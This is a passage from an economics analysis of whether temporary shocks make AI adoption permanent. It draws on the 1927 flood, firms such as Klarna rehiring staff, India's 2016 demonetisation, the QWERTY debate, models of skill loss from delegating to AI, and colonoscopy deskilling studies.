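The timing of mechanization in the flooded counties doesn't fit sunk-cost hysteresis, in which planters would have bought machines in an emergency and then stuck with them. If the emergency had caused the purchases, most of the extra machinery should have appeared at once, but it arrived over decades. Hornbeck and Naidu also put the depreciation of tractors at about 12 per cent a year. At that rate, less than a fifth of the machinery bought in 1927 would have remained by 1940, so each generation of planters must have chosen machines again.

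The planters mechanised because the workers had not come back. Hornbeck and Naidu think the evidence fits a single equilibrium, in which planters adapt to the labour available. On that view, the planters would have gone back to using the workers if they had returned in 1930. The planters' determined efforts to stop people leaving suggest they would have been glad to. Nor did the value of their land jump after the flood, as it might have if they had expected to gain from mechanising.

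The hysteresis was therefore in where people lived. In Hornbeck and Naidu's model, moving north carries a one-time cost, and the flood temporarily lowered that cost for the people it displaced. The flood also permanently destroyed whatever trust they had in the planters' protection. When the water went down, those who had left had no reason to pay to return to the conditions they had escaped.

A temporary shift to AI could persist even if every firm were willing to reverse it. If experienced call-centre staff lose their jobs during a crisis and settle into other work, their old employer may later find nobody to hire at the old wage. It would then keep using AI because labour has become scarcer, as would any new firm in the same town. Rehiring subsidies would do little unless they were large enough to draw workers back from their new jobs.

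The flood also suggests that researchers could look for lasting effects too early. A study that stopped in 1930 would have found only that farm machinery had recovered. The gap widened as better machines, including the mechanical cotton picker, came onto the market, because the counties with less cheap labour had more use for them. Something similar could happen with AI, and the persistence share could then rise above 100 per cent years after the push. However, Hornbeck and Naidu acknowledge that other causes become harder to rule out in later decades.

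### Firms that replaced people and went back

Some firms have quickly reversed decisions to replace people with AI. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million. In 2025 the company started recruiting human agents again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged the cost-cutting had gone too far.

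The Klarna figures come from 虎嗅网's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site. The article also describes a reversal at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs when it introduced an AI system to answer calls. Calls to human staff then rose, and the bank withdrew the cuts.

Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations, according to an Associated Press report (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts ...*).

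These cases are consistent with the sunk-cost model, in which firms return if the AI loses them enough money. They suggest the cost of returning was fairly low. The bank had only 45 posts to restore, and new customer-service agents need less training than new actuaries. Klarna had also avoided some of the upheaval of mass dismissals. 格隆汇's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), a Chinese financial-news item, reports that Siemiatkowski attributed a roughly 40 per cent fall in headcount partly to AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze.

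But these reversals are a weak test of hysteresis, because no temporary shock had pushed the firms into AI. They adopted it by choice, expected too much of it and then corrected the mistake. A firm that adopts AI during a staff shortage and finds that it works tolerably well has much less reason to go back.

A firm can also rehire people and keep delegating work to AI. Ford still credits AI with an important part of its quality gains, alongside its engineers' expertise. Klarna wanted customers to be able to reach a person, which it could do while leaving most routine questions to the assistant. Neither company's persistence share can therefore be calculated from headcount.

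Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Companies have good reason to announce cuts to their shareholders and keep quiet about reversing them, as Bussewitz reports. The available surveys come from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. Careerminds, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6 per cent had since refilled more than half of those jobs, and over half had started rehiring within six months. Only 8.4 per cent of respondents said the restructuring had fully met expectations and they would do it the same way again.

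The staffing company Robert Half asked a somewhat different question and got a lower figure, finding that 32 per cent of companies that had eliminated jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar ones.

虎嗅网 presents the Careerminds results as evidence of widespread regret, and they may well be, but they also imply that almost two thirds of these companies had refilled no more than half of the jobs. Even if the survey is representative, most of the firms had not returned to their original staffing. Some may have been saving money, and others may have been losing too little to justify the cost of switching back. The survey can't distinguish between these two groups, and only the second is evidence of lock-in.

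Several things seem to make switching back to human workers expensive. Many dismissed workers don't want to return to their old employer, and those who consider it are asking for more money. Firms often haven't written down how tasks such as bookkeeping are done, so they lose that knowledge when the workers leave. Dismissals can also drive away staff the firm meant to keep. Syndio, which makes software for setting pay, cut jobs in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Over the following months some of its most valued employees resigned, and by August it was advertising jobs again and had rehired an economist it had let go.

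Some firms have found cheaper ways to return to human workers. Klarna modelled its new customer-service work on ride-hailing apps, with weaker terms of employment, and one worker elsewhere got their job back after six weeks, but at 40 per cent less pay. The research firm Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, but to move some of the jobs abroad or pay less for them. In these cases people do the work again, and the lasting effect of the AI episode is on their wages.

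### India's banknotes and the digital wallet

A temporary push can have a larger effect when each firm that adopts makes adoption more attractive to others than when firms decide independently. Economists call such choices complementary. For example, a shopkeeper gains little from accepting digital payments if no customers use them, and customers gain little if no shops accept them. Everyone can then stay with cash even if they would all be better off switching together. A push that gets enough of them to switch at once may lead the rest to switch too.

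On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4 per cent of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit them at a bank, but the new notes were slow to arrive. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November, and supply was roughly back to normal by February. Throughout this period, people could still use the money in their bank accounts for electronic payments.

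Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, studied how the cash shortage caused by India's 2016 demonetisation affected the country's largest digital wallet, a phone app for paying shops. Retailers needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small ones paid no fees, so sunk costs were close to zero. The number of transactions grew by more than 150 per cent in the first week after demonetisation was announced. Growth slowed after cash returned, but users as a whole did not abandon the app.

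Because the government was also promoting electronic payments, Crouzet and colleagues compared 512 districts, rather than relying on national figures, to separate out the effect of the cash shortage. The shortage was worse in districts where the banks that distribute new notes for the central bank held a smaller share of deposits. In a district one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the value of wallet payments rose by an additional 55 per cent and the number of retailers using the wallet rose by an additional 20 per cent. These differences did not exist before November, and they remained in June 2017, when the company's data end.

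The more exposed districts also kept gaining new retailers faster through the spring, months after cash was available again. Sunk costs alone would not produce this. In a version of the model with a fixed adoption cost and no complementarity, retailers who have joined may stay, but others have no new reason to join once cash is back. The continued growth suggests that new users were attracting others.

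The value of payments also rose less in districts farther from the nearest city where the wallet was already popular. Crouzet and colleagues compared districts within the same state, allowing for distance to the state capital, and found that the rise was about 19 per cent smaller for every additional 50 kilometres. Distance did not predict changes in the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, which makes it less likely that people near these cities were keener on technology in general.

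In a simplified form, their model says that a retailer's profit with cash is 1 in normal times, and with the wallet it is

profit with wallet = 0.974 + 0.062 × share of retailers using it

A retailer who is the only one using the wallet earns 2.6 per cent less than with cash. If every retailer uses it, each earns 3.6 per cent more than with cash. The wallet and cash are equally profitable when about 42 per cent of retailers have joined, although retailers who expect the number of users to grow may join earlier. In a district with no users, the profit from cash would have to fall by 14.2 per cent before any retailer had reason to start using the wallet. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that the cash shortage lowered that profit by 21.5 per cent.

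They then ran the model without the complementarity. Adoption would have risen much as it did during the first three months but then declined, leaving the increase about 45 per cent smaller by the end of May. This estimate depends on how quickly the direct effects of the shortage wore off. If people's view of cash took three times as long to return to normal, complementarities would account for only about 25 per cent of the increase.

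By the end of May 2017 average adoption had risen by only about 6.5 percentage points, on a scale that sets the five districts with the highest adoption at 100 per cent. Most districts must therefore have been far below the 42 per cent at which the wallet pays for itself in the current month. Central bank figures show that use of mobile wallets grew quickly until at least the end of 2019, but by then new competitors and government policies could have contributed. The study provides good evidence that the shock's effects outlasted it by several months and that complementarities helped, but weaker evidence that the average district had passed the point beyond which adoption would not fall back.

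In the model, the length of a push also appears to matter more than its force. If the government had completed the swap in one month instead of three, adoption would have risen by only about 1 percentage point. Another simulation made the shortage a third smaller but longer, with the same total cost, and adoption after three years rose by 8.8 points instead of 6.4. By this reasoning, an employer who wants an AI trial to have no lasting effect should keep it short, at least where colleagues' use of the system makes it more valuable.

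Debit cards are a useful comparison because shops need a terminal to accept them and pay a fee on each sale. Existing cardholders used their cards much more during the shortage, and the increase lasted, but the number of new cards did not clearly rise. Crouzet and colleagues suggest that the higher fixed costs could explain why so few new users joined. Similarly, the firm in the worked example that faced a $1 million adoption cost did not adopt during the shortage.

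### The argument over QWERTY

If a temporary event can determine which technology a market uses, the market may end up with a bad one. The economic historian Paul David made this argument about the standard keyboard layout in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriter makers were trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it because most machines had it, and offices bought machines that had it because typists knew it. The jamming problem later disappeared, but the layout stayed. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak, soon typed fast enough to repay the cost of retraining.

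In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a technology that would have been better with the same number of users may never attract that many, even if everyone chooses sensibly. Each adopter picks whatever is best for them at the time and ignores how their choice would benefit later adopters.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the history was wrong. They found the Navy's report badly designed and noted that Dvorak had been involved in the Navy's work on typing. A later government test, in 1956, found that typists who retrained on his layout gained no advantage over QWERTY typists who received extra practice. They also argued more generally that if a better technology exists and the gains from switching exceed the costs, somebody can make money by arranging the switch, for instance by giving the first users a discount. If nobody does, the gains may be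 smaller than they look.

Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right about the keyboard, and their standard helps classify the AI examples. They would call a market's choice a failure only if people could have foreseen the better outcome and reached it at a cost below the benefit. The firm that adopted AI in the shortage is locked in as defined here, because it would not pay $450,000 for the same system today. But adopting the system was not a mistake, because the firm paid $450,000 for something worth $505,000, and keeping it is still the firm's best option.

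The Indian wallet is closer to the case David and Arthur described, with cash as the inferior technology. By the estimates above, retailers would all have earned more with the wallet, but none would have gained by adopting it first, and an offer of free membership had not persuaded them. A temporary shock led some to adopt it, which shows that a market can stay with an inferior technology for lack of coordination. That doesn't make the shock worthwhile, since household spending fell in the districts where cash was scarcest, and Crouzet and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that the policy was good for the economy.

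### Locked in to a vendor, or to AI?

Delegating to AI also involves sunk costs, but their size varies widely. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot can cancel at no cost and has sunk only the hours spent learning to use it, so any lasting effect on that person must come mainly from habit, belief or lost skill. A hospital that has connected an AI system to its records, rewritten its procedures and closed a department resembles the firm in the worked example. Mandates and crises should therefore have more lasting effects in organisations that restructure around the AI than in those that only hand out licences.

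Complementarities are probably weaker for AI than for payments. A chatbot drafts a letter equally well whether or not the recipient uses one. Within an office, colleagues can share instructions and templates, and a team can drop a manual step only when everybody has stopped relying on it. Between firms, the effect could grow if suppliers begin to send orders and invoices in forms that only AI agents handle easily. We can't infer the size of these effects from the Indian estimates, because a payment needs two parties and most delegated tasks don't.

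Dependence on AI is a different problem from dependence on one AI vendor. People who worry about lock-in often mean the second, which competition can reduce. Suppose the firm spent $90,000 of its $450,000 on things that work only with its present vendor, such as software connections and testing. It spent the other $360,000 on reorganising the work and documenting procedures, which any vendor's system could use. Moving to a rival would then cost $90,000 and would be worthwhile if the rival saved the firm more than an extra $9,000 a year. Returning to human staff would still cost $600,000.

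This firm can change vendors fairly easily but cannot easily give up AI. More competition among vendors would make it even less likely to return to human work, since it could replace a disappointing system with a better one. Rules that make it easier to move data between vendors would protect it from high prices but would not preserve the option of having people do the work. Researchers who count only the use of the assistant an employer originally required will mistake staff who have switched to a competing one for staff who have gone back to working unaided.

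A policy meant to preserve the option of returning to human workers would have to lower the $600,000 instead. A firm could keep some of the posts, write down how people do the work, or agree in advance with former staff on terms for coming back. Each measure costs money every year, so a firm will be tempted to drop it once the AI has worked well for a while. These measures also help only as long as the people concerned can still do the job.

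## Models in which lost skill makes delegation permanent

A firm can return to human work only if people can still do it, and delegation may erode that ability. People who hand tasks to AI get less practice, so their skill falls. The AI's work then looks better by comparison, and they hand over more. If this loop is strong enough, a temporary shock could start a decline in skill that continues after the shock ends.

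Falling skill produces hysteresis only if something else keeps people from practising again or makes practice stop working. In the theoretical model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), each level of AI assistance leads to its own long-run distribution of skill among workers, and more assistance shifts that distribution downwards. If assistance returned to its old level, skill would eventually recover. Recent models differ mainly in what prevents this recovery.

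### Skill and delegation that respond to each other

Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* follows one person who faces many similar tasks. Her unaided skill is s, the AI's skill is A, and both run from 0 to 1. She delegates a share p of the tasks. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

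In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks she still does herself and her remaining room to improve. The term Δps represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and her current skill, and Δ sets its strength. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

In the second equation, (1 − s)² measures how badly she does on average without help, and (1 − A)² measures how badly the AI does. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does, and less when it does worse. κ sets how fast she adjusts.

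If an outside rule fixes the share she delegates, only the first equation matters, and skill always settles at the same level:

long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, someone who delegates a third of her tasks ends up at a skill of 0.5, and someone who delegates 60 per cent ends up at 0.25. If the rule changes back, skill does too, so this is slow adjustment.

When delegation responds to results, a person can settle at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation. Between these two states is a balance point. For an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, it lies at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of one third. There she does as well as the AI, so she has no reason to delegate more or less, and practice on the other two thirds of her tasks exactly offsets forgetting.

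Mathematicians call this point a saddle. Some paths lead into it, but a small nudge off them sends her to one end or the other. These paths form a boundary across the whole range of skill and delegation. If she delegates at a level above the boundary for her level of skill, she eventually loses all her skill.

### A mandate in this model

An analyst has a skill of 0.9 and delegates a fifth of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Left alone, she would gradually stop delegating because she outperforms the AI. Then a mandate makes her delegate 60 per cent of them, and her skill starts to fall towards 0.25.

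Whether she recovers depends on how long the mandate lasts and on what she does the day it ends. Solving the equations numerically with κ = 3, the value in the paper's illustrations, gives these limits:

| After the mandate | Skill she must still have | Longest mandate she recovers from |
|---|---|---|
| She goes straight back to delegating 20% | 0.36 | 5.2 time units |
| She starts from 60% and adjusts gradually | 0.78 | 1.0 time unit |

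In the second row, she can be trapped while she is still much better than the AI. At a skill of 0.75, for example, she has good reason to delegate less, and does. But she is still delegating more than half her tasks, so her skill falls faster than her delegation. When her skill has fallen to the AI's level, she still delegates more than a third of her tasks. After that, the AI outperforms her, and she starts delegating more again.

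If the mandate had required 80 per cent, even a single day of it would have trapped an analyst who adjusted gradually. This odd result comes from equating p, a tendency that people form from experience, with the level of delegation that a mandate imposes. Someone who never wanted to delegate that much could stop as soon as the mandate ended, as in the first row. Firm conclusions about mandates therefore require evidence on habit as well as the model, and the experiments on assigned chatbot use suggest that many people stop quickly.

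The trap also lasts only if delegation stays high. When someone stops delegating altogether, the forgetting term drops to zero and skill always grows back. An analyst with a skill of 0.1 would need about 3 time units without AI to reach 0.5. A long enough outage or ban could therefore reverse the effect of a mandate.

### Why better AI makes the trap larger

Huang and Vishnoi prove that as the AI's skill rises, the boundary moves down, so people end up without skill from a wider range of starting points. A better AI outperforms more people, who then delegate more and practise less.

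If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation share of one ninth. Before the change, a worker with a skill of 0.6 who delegated a fifth of her tasks did better than the AI, and she could have delegated up to about 43 per cent without being trapped. Now the AI does better than her, and her delegation starts to rise even without a mandate.

The loss also takes longer to become visible when the AI is better. Someone who starts at a skill of 0.4 and never uses AI would overtake an AI of skill 0.5 after about 0.7 time units, but would need about 11 to overtake one of skill 0.9. An employer who compared delegating with working unaided before that point would see only gains from delegation.

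As AI improves, weaker or shorter temporary shocks can at first make delegation permanent for people who would otherwise have recovered. But as the AI's skill approaches 1, people who never experienced a shock also cross the boundary, and the persistence share falls towards zero.

### Battu's threshold

In Battu's model, skill can keep falling even if people stop using AI. The skill in question is "adaptive capacity", the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and people maintain it through exploration, such as diagnosing a fault, trying alternatives and revising their work. AI use takes the place of some of this. With the parameters from the paper's illustrations, where e is exploration and z is capacity, the model is

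e = 0.85 − 0.6 × AI use

change in z = 4ez²(1 − z) − (1 − e)z

The first term in the second equation is regeneration and the second is depreciation. The exponent in z² creates the threshold. Halving capacity halves depreciation, but when capacity is low, it cuts regeneration to about a quarter of its previous level. Battu justifies the exponent by arguing that people need mentors, established routines and some existing competence to get much out of exploration.

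Without AI, e is 0.85, and regeneration equals depreciation when z(1 − z) = 0.15/3.4, or about 0.044. The solutions are z = 0.046 and z = 0.954. Capacity settles at 0.954 if it starts above 0.046, but shrinks towards zero if it starts below, even though people are exploring as much as they ever did.

Battu's fourth proposition covers temporary AI use, which does permanent damage only if it leaves capacity below 0.046. How long that takes depends strongly on how heavy the use is. For someone who starts at 0.954, the equations give:

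| AI use during the shock | Exploration | Where capacity is heading | Time until it falls below 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.71 | Never |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0 | 32 time units |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0 | 7.9 time units |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 5.1 time units |

If a shock covers less than about 58 per cent of people's work, capacity never falls below the threshold, however long the shock lasts. A mandate that covers half of their work would therefore have no permanent effect on this skill. Just above 58 per cent, capacity declines so slowly that few temporary shocks would last long enough to push it below the threshold.

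The model's time unit has no fixed length, but data on skill loss allow a rough conversion to calendar time. With no exploration, capacity halves every 0.69 time units. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a decay curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of unused skills and found a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills. If capacity decays at that rate, one time unit is about ten weeks, and full AI use would have to last almost a year to cross the threshold.

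A three-month mandate of full AI use would then cut capacity from 0.95 to about 0.47, but capacity would be back above 0.9 about three months after the mandate ended. The conversion is crude, since the measured losses level off while capacity in the model keeps falling towards zero, and Battu did not fit the other parameters to data. Still, this estimate gives no reason to expect a short shock to do permanent damage through this mechanism.

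The model also takes AI use as given, so it shows how a temporary rise in AI use can permanently reduce skill, but not why people would go on delegating. Explaining that requires the further assumption that people with little capacity left choose to use AI more. Battu raises a related possibility, that AI replaces more of people's own exploration when their capacity is low, but leaves it out of the main model.

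An AI ban would help tell the two models apart. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people recover if the ban lasts long enough, whereas in Battu's, those below the threshold keep losing capacity during the ban unless someone retrains them.

### Can skill regrow from zero?

Park, Kim and Han (2026) make the strongest claim of irreversibility in *The enrichment paradox*, named after a result from ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population. In their simulations, human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert ability. They say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

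Their equation for skill H, when people delegate a share D of their tasks, is

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the model, people learn at a rate roughly proportional to the skill they already have. If ε is zero, someone with no skill never learns, which Park and colleagues compare to bacteria that cannot regain lost genes. But forgetting is also proportional to skill, so skill approaches zero without reaching it, and anyone with a little left regains the rest after giving up AI.

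For people who do start at zero, the model sets ε at 0.01 to represent what education can rebuild. Park and colleagues write that recovery to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units, but their own equation gives about 92 with their learning rate of 0.05 and no delegation. Recovery is very slow at first but speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere they report recovery times of 28 to 78 units, depending on ε. The model therefore supports a slow recovery if people stop delegating, but not the claim about centuries.

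### Copying colleagues during a free offer

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which everyone works either with AI or without it. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which is 1 for a full expert and lower for everyone else, while AI-assisted work has the same value for everyone. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and is more likely to copy that colleague's way of working if it has a higher value.

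In this model, skill rises with practice and falls with AI use at steady rates, with no extra penalty for people who have little left. Delegation can become permanent because people who stop using AI have almost no skill and do poorly at first. Nobody wants to copy them, and they may go back to AI before they have relearned enough to be worth copying. A population that depends on AI returns to working without it only if each person who stops using it persuades, on average, more than one colleague to stop before going back to it.

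With the paper's main parameters, the outcome depends on the value of AI-assisted work as follows:

| Value of AI-assisted work | A population of experts | A population that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | Keeps working unaided | Returns to unaided work |
| 0.32 to 1 | Keeps working unaided | Stays with AI |
| Above 1 | Moves to AI | Stays with AI |

Lambiotte then simulated something like a temporary free offer. The value of AI-assisted work rose from 0.6 to 1.2, stayed there for a set time and dropped back to 0.6. People also occasionally switched at random, which narrows the middle range in the table, but 0.6 still falls inside it. When the offer lasted 15 time units, the population returned to unaided work in every run. At 16 units it stayed with AI in 30 per cent of runs, and at 17 it did so in all of them. If people reconsider how they work about once a week, 16 to 17 units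 is roughly four months.

As with the habit threshold described earlier, one extra week produces almost all of the change. Real offices would probably change more gradually, because people differ in how fast they forget and how often they reconsider. The timing also depends on the rate of forgetting. If skill fades half as fast (again a half-life of about 48 days, if one time unit is a week), the offer has to last about 21 weeks.

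Whether a population returns to unaided work depends on who has the skill, so average skill does not predict it. In one set of simulations, every run started with 70 per cent of people using AI and a mean skill of 0.6, but some populations went back to unaided work and others ended up with everyone using AI. Populations returned when the people still working unaided had enough of the skill. A given amount of skill contributed about three times as much to a return when it belonged to them as when it belonged to AI users, who were losing it. By this reasoning, a mandate that exempts a few experts should be easier to reverse than one that covers everybody, even if the office's average skill is the same when the mandate ends.

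### How much depends on the assumptions

Battu's threshold exists only if returns are increasing, meaning that each hour of exploration adds more when people have more capacity. If the exponent on z is 1 instead of 2, the threshold disappears and capacity recovers from any level above zero once AI use ends. Taken literally, the version with a threshold also implies that beginners with capacity below 0.046 could never learn by practising, even though all experts start as beginners. But beginners have teachers, which fits Battu's point about mentors and routines. The assumption is therefore more plausible for a firm or profession that has lost its experienced people than for one person who is out of practice.

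Other models produce hysteresis without increasing returns. In Lambiotte's model, it comes from copying. In Krakauer's, it arises because people rely on a tool much more once their competence falls below a critical level. Krakauer's model measures tool availability from 0 to 1, and a well-trained person stays competent up to about 0.87. Once competence has collapsed, it returns only if availability drops below about 0.38. If a mandate raised availability from 0.6 to 0.9 for long enough and then ended, people would stay dependent at 0.6, even though they were competent at that level before the mandate.

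Most of these models also treat a person who has lost a skill like one who never had it. People usually relearn things faster than they first learned them, as Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the 1880s when he memorised lists of syllables. Krakauer uses a distinction from memory research between how firmly people have stored something and how easily they can retrieve it. Someone who does badly after a year of AI use may still have the skill stored and only find it harder to retrieve.

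Faster relearning makes each of these traps smaller. In Battu's model, doubling the regeneration rate halves the threshold to 0.023, and the period of full AI use needed to cross it lengthens from 5.1 to 8.5 time units. In Lambiotte's model, if people relearn twice as fast, a dependent population returns once the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.49, instead of 0.32. How fast people forget doesn't change that figure, but it does affect how soon a temporary advantage locks them in. Experiments that measure only how much skill people lose with AI therefore leave out the relearning rate, which determines whether they can come back.

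The basic versions also assume that people learn nothing from the work they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi relaxed this assumption by letting people learn from the AI's answers. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, someone who delegates everything ends up with half the AI's skill instead of none. She still does worse than the AI, so she has no reason to stop delegating.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can keep workers involved in AI-assisted cases, where they learn from the AI's output and from stepping in when it fails. The most they can learn is proportional to the AI's chance of working multiplied by its chance of failing, which falls from 0.09 to about 0.01 as reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent. Learning from AI may therefore offer the least protection against skill loss where the AI is most reliable. In Battu's model, by contrast, an AI that prompts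 people to explore more would raise their capacity, so using it more would help.

The trap can disappear altogether because AI-assisted work becomes less original, and so less valuable, as more people use similar tools. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes this crowding effect. In the simplest version of its model, two stable states exist only if declining skill reduces value by more than crowding does. In the paper's example, crowding reduces value by a quarter of the value of expert work. The trap would then vanish if unaided skill never fell below about three quarters of an expert's level, so it matters whether real skill loss levels off, and where.

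No study has yet observed the two stable states that these models predict. Huang and Vishnoi, Battu and Lambiotte all say they did not calibrate their models to data. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect, because it rests on accounts of airline pilots who seldom fly by hand, lose confidence and then rely on the autopilot even more.

Park and colleagues fit their equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they used internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and no country in the data gave up the technology. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not their threshold. The models show that permanent delegation could follow from ordinary assumptions about practice and forgetting, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is or how many months a mandate would have to last to cause it.

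### A trap, or simply a better tool

People may also keep delegating because the AI does the job better than they ever did. In Lambiotte's model, this happens when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Even full experts then switch to AI, so a temporary push only makes them switch sooner. People lose their skill in this case too, so a drop in unaided performance after a mandate does not show that the mandate made delegation permanent.

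The case for calling it a trap is strongest in the middle range. At a value of 0.6, people who depend on AI produce 40 per cent less than they would as experts, and they keep using it because each compares only today's results. If skills take about five weeks to adapt, someone who had lost all skill and then stopped using AI would do worse than before for four to five weeks. After about eleven weeks she would have made up all the output she lost, and she would be well ahead from then on.

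Liebowitz and Margolis, the critics of the QWERTY story, would ask why no employer pays for those eleven weeks. An employer might fear that the worker will take her recovered skill to another firm, or might not realise that the AI's work is worse. Relearning may also take far longer than the model assumes. If it took ten times as long, as it might for a surgeon or an actuary, the worker would need about two years to make up the loss, and few employers would wait. Traps are therefore most likely where skill is slow to rebuild and the quality of the work is hard to judge.

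The range in which a trap is possible also shrinks as AI improves. Park and colleagues measure AI against experts by averaging over four professional benchmarks. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had reached 96 per cent of expert level by April 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. In their model, once AI matches experts, full dependence is the only stable outcome, with or without a temporary shock. People then lose nothing on the task itself, but they may still need the skill to check the AI or to take over when it fails.

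The retraining test that Battu proposes could separate the two cases if researchers then let people choose how to work. If people mostly work unaided once their skill is back, the lost skill had kept them delegating. If they return to the AI, they probably prefer it.

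## Human performance after AI is taken away

The models of permanent delegation assume that people lose skill while they delegate, and most assume that practice restores it. Several experiments have checked the first assumption by letting people use AI and then testing them without it. Hardly any tested the same people again later, so there is much less evidence on whether skill recovers.

People can perform poorly without AI because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or are putting in less effort. Suppose a firm's software for calculating depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of its equipment, stops working, and three accountants get the same calculation wrong by hand. The first did these calculations for years but has forgotten the rules. The second joined after the firm installed the software and never learned them. The third knows the rules but doesn't check his figures because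 he expects the software back by lunchtime.

The accountants would recover at different speeds. The one who made little effort could get the calculation right the same afternoon if his manager insisted. The one who forgot the rules would need a refresher, and the one who never learned them would have to start from the beginning with somebody who can still teach her.

Researchers can roughly separate these causes. Testing people before they start using AI shows whether they already had the skill. Paying some of them for correct answers after AI is taken away shows how much better they can do when they try. Most of the studies below did only one of these or neither.

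### Two studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on and off automatically, depending on the date. In the three months before installation, 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In about three months afterwards, the same doctors found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall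 of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had learned the skill. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. Around the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

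Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which left the result almost unchanged. But the reason for the examination was unknown in 37 per cent of cases. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

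The examinations done with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than in unaided examinations before the software arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Regular AI use may have reduced the doctors' performance so much that the AI's help could not make up for it, but a simpler explanation is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

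The size of the fall also varied between doctors and centres. The rate dropped by 15.1 points among the five women doctors and by 2.9 points among the fourteen men, though the men's drop could be chance. The centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, as tends to happen when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after the clinic had removed it.

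This sequence is much closer to a temporary shock, because people gained access to the AI and then lost it, and the researchers measured what effects remained. The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work during a period when they still used AI on other days and knew they would have it again, so it can't show what happens after AI use ends.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
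|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Rate with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later unaided rate | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later against before | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.76 to 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.34 |

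The odds ratio compares the odds of a find in the later unaided examinations with the odds before AI, so a value below 1 means that doctors found less. The ratios in the table adjust for which doctor did each examination but not for differences between patients. The overall rate for the less experienced Norwegians rose by more than 4 points because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps from the start did few of the later examinations. Their ratio is close to 1 because it adjusts for this change.

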